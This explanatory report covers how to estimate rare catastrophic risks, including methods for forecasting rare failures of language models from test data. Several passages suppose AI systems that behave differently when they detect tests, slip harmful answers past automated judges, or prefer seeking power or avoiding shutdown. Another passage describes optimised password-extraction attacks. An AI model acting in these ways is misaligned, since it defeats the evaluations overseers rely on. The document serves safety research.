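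A fault model covers only the paths to failure that someone has thought of. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out internal fires, floods or both, so analysts assess those hazards separately and less exactly. Plants also don't usually have to report the failure of a single backup when others remain. Precursor analysis is therefore better for identifying which known weaknesses need attention than for estimating the total risk.

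### When the calculation may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. A report that calculates the risk of a catastrophe gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

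Suppose a report calculates a catastrophe's probability as 10⁻⁹ but has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the probability is 10⁻⁴. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the calculated risk. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, and get just over one in a million.

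Refining the original calculation further would barely change these totals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure would be hardly more useful than 10⁻¹² to someone deciding whether to run the collider, because any plausible chance of a flaw in the calculation would be larger than both.

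A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. The theory, the model or the arithmetic can be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected one form of lithium. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State used about 30 steps to put one risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the analysis would be about 0.3%.

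The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. It is roughly the probability a reader would have given without the report, so estimating it again requires choosing a reference class. Retractions don't help, because a mistaken safety argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues calculated that, if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider and the safety argument had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low value without further argument was too bold. A physicist who saw no plausible way for the collider to destroy the Earth could reasonably have disagreed.

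Correcting for possible mistakes raises a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ because a risk that small has almost no room to fall. The correction is harder to justify for a calculated risk of 30%, which a mistake could just as easily have made too high as too low. One practical way to guard against mistakes is to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider uses three arguments in this way. The first is that black holes should evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar ones that dense matter would have trapped. The third is that even if they were stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly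 to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Physicists also defended colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Earth. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a gap in this argument, which Ord and colleagues describe. People can only ask the question on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival alone doesn't show how dangerous the universe is. By then, the New York collider had been running for five years on a safety case with this gap.

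The *anthropic shadow* is a supposed bias in estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophes that would have left no observers can't appear in anyone's history, so people who rely on their own history may underestimate the danger. The bias does not affect estimates for dam failures or reactor meltdowns, because many people survive to record them.

Suppose the annual risk of human extinction is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and both are equally likely at the start. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 300 years is about 5% under the higher risk and 97% under the lower one. If humanity does survive and this counts as ordinary evidence, the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of the lower risk, and the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 5%. But anyone alive after 300 years will observe that humanity has survived, whichever risk is real. On the strongest version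 of the anthropic shadow, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the higher risk stays at 50%.

The argument against the anthropic shadow is that survival was not guaranteed. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen has good reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. Similarly, someone living at the start of the 300 years could have calculated that, if people were still alive at the end, the lower risk would be about 95% probable. The survivors have learned only that they survived, so it would be strange for them to reject that conclusion.

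Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that a universe with many inhabited planets would contain some survivors whether the risk is high or low, so the existence of survivors is weak evidence about the risk. How much this helps them depends on how observers should reason about their own place among all observers, which is disputed. Even then, a higher risk would leave fewer long-lived civilisations and make it more surprising to be in one.

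Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument by considering when the Earth formed. If events that destroy planets were common, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Combining this with an earlier analysis of colliders, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. Correcting the flaw in the original argument therefore gave no reason for greater alarm. The new figure still depends on a model of how planets form and on the reasoning about observers, so it is open to the same doubt as any other tiny probability.

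The case against a complete anthropic shadow, in which humanity's survival would be no evidence at all about extinction risk, is stronger than the case for one, because humanity might not have survived and ignoring that it did discards information. But thousands of years without extinction give only some evidence about the risk from asteroids, which were a threat throughout, and almost none about the risk from a technology that did not exist for most of that time.

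### What is missing for AI

For advanced AI, the counting methods are the first to fail. Even if every year had carried the same risk, ten years without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of about 26% per year. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate with so few trials.) Counting millions of conversations with AI systems instead would give a tiny upper bound for each conversation, but the total risk could still be large because millions more conversations would follow. The trials also differ from one another because developers keep replacing the systems.

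For advanced AI, the estimate depends even more on the choice of reference class than it does for chemical plants. No new technology has caused human extinction, which suggests a low base rate. Comparing advanced AI with the arrival of a more capable species suggests a much higher one. Each comparison captures something the other leaves out, and there is no record of how well either predicts the effects of machines that can outthink people.

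Precursor analysis is limited by the lack of an agreed fault model for turning an AI incident into a probability of catastrophe, even though AI systems do produce incidents that people can investigate. An analyst could draw a tree in which a system acquires a harmful aim, passes its safety tests, gains access to important computers and resists attempts to stop it. Statistical extrapolation from tests might supply some of the failure rates, but the rest would be guesses, and experts do not agree that these are the right branches.

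The branches would also be hard to treat as independent. Reactor engineers already have to allow for a flood that disables several pumps at once. With AI, the ability that lets a system get past one safeguard may help it get past the others, and a system that detects a test may behave differently during it. Multiplying separate failure rates could therefore make the danger look far too small.

The correction that Ord and colleagues propose matters less when the estimate is high. It would hardly change a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe, but it would greatly weaken a developer's claim that a particular system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

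*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, and defends the use of rough expert judgments. Like AI experts, the engineers who warned about the shuttle had no large statistical trials. But they were worried about a known part, the seals in the booster rockets, and could examine earlier flights. AI experts have much less evidence to constrain their initial estimates. If one expert starts at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 will raise their estimates to about 9% and 1 in 10,000, and they may still disagree about whether to act.

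## Forecasting rare AI failures from near-failures in tests

A fault tree for an AI catastrophe would need a failure rate for each branch, including how often a system does something its developer trained it not to do. Developers usually estimate such rates by sending the system test queries and counting the bad answers. If there are none, the test gives only an upper bound on the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model showed no case of one unwanted behaviour in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 930, and at that rate a billion queries would produce about a million failures.

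Counting failures also discards information. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same query can get a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on one try in 10,000. Suppose two test queries both got refusals, but the chance of a harmful answer was 1% for the first and one in a trillion for the second. A simple count treats the two alike, even though the first was a near-failure.

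Near-failures are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

### Scoring queries and fitting a line

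Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, published *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* in 2025. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Researchers can estimate p by asking a model the same query many times. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities, however small p is.

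Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. The score can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

Next they look at how rare the high scores are. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The highest of 1,000 test scores is roughly the level that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest is the level that 2 in 1,000 exceed, and so on. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

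log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst query among n, they find the score Q(n) that only 1 query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print the last line with the opposite sign on b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which

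S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so log S(x) is close to −(x − μ)/β. This is a straight line in x with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

They argue for the Gumbel family in particular by analogy. Searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training a model for longer, and the errors of language models fall in a regular way with more training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the line depends on how well it forecasts.

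### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the line through the ten highest scores runs from −2.5 at 1 in 100 to −2.0 at 1 in 1,000. With base-10 logarithms for the line, a is −2 and b is −7, so Q(n) = (log₁₀ n − 7)/2. The score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Chance that one answer to it is a failure |
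| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The last two rows are forecasts. Jones and colleagues call the final column the *worst-query risk*. They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer. If the line also describes the lower scores, the aggregate risk for the 1,000 test queries is about 0.1%, so the developer would almost certainly have counted no failures. For 100,000 queries it is roughly 40%, far more than 6.6%, because many queries each add a small risk.

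The third forecast quantity is the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. On this line, only about 1 query in 54 million would produce a failure more than half the time. An attacker looking for a reliable way to misuse the model would therefore have to search for a long time, although a persistent attacker could succeed by luck much sooner.

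Small changes in the test results alter these forecasts considerably. If the top query had a 0.03% chance of failure instead of 0.06%, a line through the two end points would give 2.7% at 100,000 queries. If the top query had a 0.12% chance, the line would give 13%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models from 2024, two of them without safety training, were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

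The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results instead of a line to the highest ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

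The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relied on a single forecast would probably get a useful answer but could get a wildly wrong one, and the published method gives no margin of error to help tell which. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors amounted to less than two percentage points on average.

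A particular sentence is also a poor proxy for a harmful answer, because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But this task was easier, because the smallest nonzero probability measurable with 500 answers is 0.2%.

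Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a model that assists its sales staff, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When none of the test instructions had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.19 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. They acknowledge that a model's choices on such questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

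### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions, they split the error in the forecast of the highest score into three parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from which queries happen to be sampled. The highest score in a test of 1,000 queries might be one that only 1 query in 3,000 exceeds, or one that 1 in 400 exceed. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, it makes forecasts too high on average, which is consistent with the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found.

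The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than a straight line predicts as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The third part is the most worrying, because it can only make the forecast too low. In the worked example, suppose that 1 query in 20,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, so the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 6.6%. But those 100,000 queries would contain about five in the unusual format, so the true worst-query risk would be at least 50%. The ten highest test scores could still lie on a perfect line, so a good fit would not rule out this error.

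Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

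This is much worse than the 34% rate of underestimates in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions, so the test set and the simulated deployment contained the same kinds of query. Real users' queries are more varied. The two studies also measured different failures in different models, so they don't show how often the method would underestimate the risk when a developer used it. But the later result is a good reason not to treat a low forecast as proof of safety.

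### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula cannot make up for kinds of queries missing from the test, because the common queries may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast failures in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error.

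A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a trial without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method avoids this by using only adjustments that would lower the given query's risk score.

They tested the new method on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most attempts to extract the password were moderately difficult to resist, and 0.32% used text that a search algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 attempts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training, which aims only to reduce the risk, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second setting, where a simulated agent had to avoid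 traps on a grid, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by a factor of 15.

The results on real toxic prompts were more modest. Early attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The score in the password game covered only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later on. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model, using 8,064 longer replies from the original version and 8,064 from the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none, which suggests that the trained model had not learned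 this trick. But the training sets already contained the rare, optimised attacks, so the experiment is evidence only that training helps with rare dangers someone has already identified.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

*Importance sampling* is a way to estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, counts the copy's failures, and corrects for the alteration. For N sampled answers, the estimate is

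failure rate = (1/N) × the sum, over the failures, of p(answer)/q(answer)

where p(answer) is the original model's probability of giving that exact answer and q(answer) is the copy's.

Suppose the original fails in 1 answer in 10,000, always with the same sentence, and the copy produces that sentence in 1 answer in 5. A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy contains about 200 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the original's failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original would probably have contained no failures.

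The method works badly if one kind of failure is much rarer in the copy than in the original. Suppose the original has two harmful sentences, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the copy produces the first in 1 answer in 5 but the second in only 1 in a million. Nearly every sample of 1,000 answers will miss the second sentence and give an estimate of about half the true rate. If the second sentence does appear, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 5%, or 500 times the true rate. Individual estimates are therefore misleading, even though their average over many samples is correct.

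Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They also found that the risk could change by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded the harmful requests, even without trying to defeat the safeguards. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request in other words. These estimates are more useful as inputs to a forecast over many queries, where they could replace the particular sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on.

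For rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues trained the altered copy by adjusting the original's parameters (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models, using artificial events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. But the training needs a signal that guides the copy towards the failure. If that signal leaves out some of the ways to fail, the copy may rarely produce them, and consistent results on the failures it does produce will not show that others are missing.

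Reichherzer and colleagues combined the same idea with extrapolation. Their method applies when a developer has given a model extra training to suppress a failure. They reverse that training's effect on the model's word probabilities, then continue in the same direction past the original model until failures are common. They count the failures there, estimate how quickly the failure rate changes along the way, and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. One test involved code for comparing secret tokens, where a careless comparison can leak information through its running time. Two thousand trials of the trained model typically produced no failures, so those trials could not have shown whether the extra training had helped.

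Altering the model can be risky in a way that extrapolation is not. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test. A harmful paragraph in a laboratory's files does little damage, but an agent with access to real computers could do a lot.

### Testing without access to the model's internals

Outside testers can usually only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers, without altering the model or seeing its word probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation and tested it on answers that run far too long or repeat themselves endlessly.

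The method reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. A random process generates 1,000 prompts, and the testers keep the 100 that produced the longest answers. They then make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the shortest of those 100. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, from which they again keep the top tenth. Each round reaches answers about ten times as rare as the last. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium setting, about 23% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens after three rounds. The estimated probability of an answer that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries.

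This probability applies only to prompts from that random process, which are strings of tokens unlike most users' questions. Changing the process sometimes changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in actual use. Their method also works only for failures that come in degrees. A long answer can be treated as a near-failure because an answer gets longer before it becomes endless, but there may be no similar sequence of steps towards an agent's decision to delete a database.

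The four approaches answer different questions:

| Approach | What the tester needs | What it estimates | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending a line from the highest scores | Risk scores for a representative sample of queries | The worst queries in a larger deployment | The line bends, or a rare kind of query is missing |
| Importance sampling with an altered copy | The model's word probabilities and a way to alter it | The failure rate for a given query | The copy neglects some ways to fail |
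| Reversing safety training | Word probabilities from before and after the training | The failure rate for given prompts | The failure rate changes unevenly along the way |
| Searching in stages | Prompts, answers and a graded measure of severity | The failure rate for artificial prompts | The prompts differ from real ones |

A developer with full access has good reason to use the first two together, since importance sampling can provide better scores for the line. Both give only a rate for one branch of a fault tree, not the probability of a catastrophe.

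### Failures that the tests leave out

All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance and recognise it when it occurs. Like a reactor's fault model, they therefore leave out any harm that nobody has thought of. The example of the unusual format shows that a test can also leave out types of query that nobody has thought of, and a larger test helps only if its queries come from the right population.

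The inputs a language model receives in use keep changing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts language models with conventional safety software, for which engineers can justify a fixed distribution of demands. A language model's users, their purposes, their languages and the material they supply all vary over time. Attackers also adapt to whatever the developer has blocked.

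Even a small mismatch between test and deployment can ruin a forecast of the extremes. A kind of query that occurs once in a million barely affects any average comparison between the two, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password game's test set only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment set from the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

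Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, using the queries people actually send. A rise in the highest probability measured would be a weak signal that the model is getting closer to a failure, and the fitted line could be used to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. This would reduce the mismatch between test queries and real ones, though the forecasts would still depend on past queries resembling future ones.

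A model that behaves differently when tested is a harder problem. If it recognises test queries and answers them safely, the queries' elicitation probabilities will be low, and a line through the ten highest scores will correctly forecast its behaviour in a much larger test. Adding more queries of the same sort would make the forecast more precise but no more relevant to real use. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because the weights convert the altered copy's failures into the original's failure rate on the test queries, not on the queries it would receive in deployment. Angell and colleagues raise the related concern that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the automated judge fails to recognise. Replaying real users' queries would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but an agent in a simulated computer network may still notice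 that the network isn't real.

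## How people overreact and underreact to faint evidence

Experiments suggest that people make too much of weak evidence, yet histories of disasters are full of warnings that people ignored. Hindsight explains some of this conflict, since investigators search for warnings only after an accident. Most of the rest comes from the difference between noticing a sign and judging how much it should change an estimate. People tend to overrate a very weak sign when they are paying attention to it, but they often fail to notice rare signs at all. Many of the signs that disaster investigators call weak are also quite strong by the standards of the experiments.

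### One card from one of two decks

For decades, researchers have shown people balls or cards drawn from one of two containers and asked them which one. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews these experiments, in which people mostly change their estimates too little. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that earlier single-signal experiments of this kind had never used a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

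A repeat of the experiment used 500 online participants and likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. If 52% of the green deck and 48% of the purple deck were spades, seeing a spade should have raised the participant's estimate of the probability of green from 50% to 52%. Almost everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. On average, participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were.

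Augenblick and colleagues explain this with a model in which people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They define strength, S, as the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Someone who knows that an estimate of S is rough will sensibly pull it towards a typical value, which makes weak signals look stronger and strong ones look weaker. If strengths and errors both follow log-normal distributions, then

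average perceived strength = k × S^β

Here β is 1 for someone who judges strength perfectly and falls towards 0 as the errors grow, while k depends partly on what strength the person expects. Perceived and true strength are equal when

k × S^β = S

S = k^(1/(1 − β))

The card experiment gave k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, so the switch comes at a strength of about 0.6. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time. The fitted curve implies these responses:

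| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct probability | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

The overreactions are large relative to the evidence but amount to only about one percentage point, less than the underreactions. The cloudy seepage in the dam example had a likelihood ratio of 5, so it falls in the range where people underreact. If the curve applied to dams, an inspector would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse to about 1 in 280 instead of 1 in 200. The seepage looks weak because collapses are so rare, but by the experiment's standards it would be a strong signal.

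In a follow-up with another 500 people, the starting probability of the green deck was a half, a third or a quarter. The switch came at a slightly higher ratio, about 2.1. In both experiments the bias shrank as people gained practice. People also rarely reacted to uninformative evidence. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers in the first experiment stayed at exactly 50%.

Participants also misjudged the value of information, buying too many weak signals and too few strong ones when they could pay to see cards. A safety team with the same habit would spend its time collecting ambiguous incident reports when it could have paid for one decisive test.

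### Basketball games and markets

Augenblick and colleagues also recruited 500 basketball fans, because problems about card decks may feel like a maths exam. The fans read about an imaginary game and estimated each team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. A basket in the first quarter is much weaker evidence of who will win than one in the last minutes of a close game. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

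The switch between overreaction and underreaction came around the third quarter. On the fitted curve, it falls at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, well below the 1.8 for cards. Because the switch point varies by setting, it is risky to apply either figure to reactors or AI systems.

Markets offer higher stakes, but nobody knows the correct probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require them. For a probability p, *movement* is the sum of its squared changes, and *uncertainty* is p(1 − p). If p rises from 50% to 60%, movement is 0.1², or 0.01, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24, also by 0.01. If p then drops back to 50%, movement totals 0.02, but uncertainty has returned to 0.25. The two quantities can differ like this by chance in a single case, but over many cases, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average for anyone who follows Bayes' rule.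 Movement that exceeds this average fall suggests overreaction.

The researchers applied this test to bets on about 260,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Betting prices moved more than the information justified early in games and too little later. Option prices moved too much until roughly ten trading days before the contracts expired, after which the pattern reversed or disappeared. These results fit the theory but support it less strongly than the experiments do, because the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for signal strength, and because other biases, such as neglect of base rates, can also cause excess movement.

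### Vivid evidence and extensive evidence

A likelihood ratio combines how extreme the evidence looks with how much of it there is. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky called these the *strength* and *weight* of evidence, so their "strength" is narrower than the S in the card model. Tversky summarised their studies in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), and the two published them in full in 1992. They found that people paid too much attention to strength, such as the proportion of heads in a sample or the warmth of a reference letter, and too little to weight, such as the sample's size or the credibility of the letter's writer.

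Suppose one bag holds 60% red balls and 40% blue, another holds 40% red and 60% blue, and someone draws from one of them, returning each ball. Every red ball multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 1.5, and every blue ball divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three reds in three draws multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Fifty-three reds in a hundred draws multiply them by 1.5⁶, or about 11. The second sample is much stronger evidence for the mostly red bag, even though it looks like an even split.

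Griffin and Tversky found that people were overconfident when a small sample showed a lopsided result and underconfident when a large sample showed a slight one. A dramatic video of one malfunction is therefore likely to get too much attention, and a small rise in the failure rate over thousands of routine tests too little. Augenblick and colleagues replicated part of this result, finding that people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. The shortfall was about the same at all strengths, so it adds to the tendency to underuse combined signals that students showed in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey.

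### Noticing that conditions have changed

In the card experiments, the deck stays the same, but a real danger can appear after observation begins, as when a sound dam starts to erode. Cade Massey and George Wu studied this kind of problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Their participants watched a series of coloured balls and estimated the probability that the balls had started coming from a different container.

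Suppose the chance of a switch before each draw is q, and p is the current probability that one has already happened. Before the next ball appears, that probability rises to

p + (1 − p) × q

Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by the ball's likelihood ratio. Two cases, both starting from p = 0, show how much the setting matters:

| Setting | Chance of a switch before each draw | Likelihood ratio of each sign | Probability after one sign | After two |
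| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable, with noisy signs | 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 7% |
| Unstable, with clear signs | 20% | 9 | 69% | 96% |

Massey and Wu found that people pay attention to the signs but neglect the system that produces them. Someone who answers 30% after one sign in both settings overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second, and participants in the experiments showed this pattern. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found a similar pattern when people forecast product demand.

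Most rare catastrophes are closer to the stable setting in Massey and Wu's experiments, so their research suggests that people will overreact to a single noisy sign. But a technology can become less stable without anyone noticing, and people who have learned to discount noise may then respond too slowly to clear evidence. Unlike the participants in those experiments, safety officials usually don't know how often such changes happen.

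### When there are more than two possibilities

Most of these experiments offer only two explanations, while a strange reading at a chemical plant could have a dozen. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) varied the number of possibilities from two to eleven. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely possibilities, but most overreacted when there were three, and the overreaction grew as the number rose.

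Their explanation involves both attention and imprecise calculation. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be one of five types, with chances of 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of rising in price. If the price rises, the probability of the best type should go from 20% to 28% (0.7/2.5). But the best type fits a price rise better than any other, so it draws people's attention and they give it too much probability at the expense of the middle types. With only two types there is no middle, and people underreact because their calculation is imprecise.

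If warnings work the same way, people will focus on the explanation that best matches the sign, even when more ordinary explanations together are far more likely. A chatbot's threatening message resembles what a hostile machine would write, and that resemblance could lead people to overlook a mundane cause. Ba and colleagues also found that people overreact to surprising signals and underreact to expected ones, which also suggests excessive alarm about an unfamiliar danger. With many early warnings, however, people are unsure how the signals arise, or the signals have no clear order from good news to bad. The researchers' model predicts underreaction in some complex cases like these.

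Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, show that the basic pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones arises when people neglect one feature of the evidence, but that neglecting several can make them overreact to both. An earlier presentation of the work, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025), describes an experiment in which people judged from monthly profits whether a firm was good or bad. Some firms' profits carried over heavily from month to month, so a surprising month was only weak evidence of those firms' quality. Participants noticed the size of the surprise but mostly neglected how much profits carried over. When carry-over was high, a larger surprise could therefore produce a larger overreaction, even though it was also a stronger signal.

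The way researchers present evidence can also affect how people react to it. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports overreaction to informative signals in every condition, including a standard one with urns. One class of participants overreacted considerably more when the same kind of problem came as a story, but another class showed no difference. Laboratory results about balls and cards may therefore understate how strongly some people react to a vivid account of danger.

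### A forecast about Myanmar

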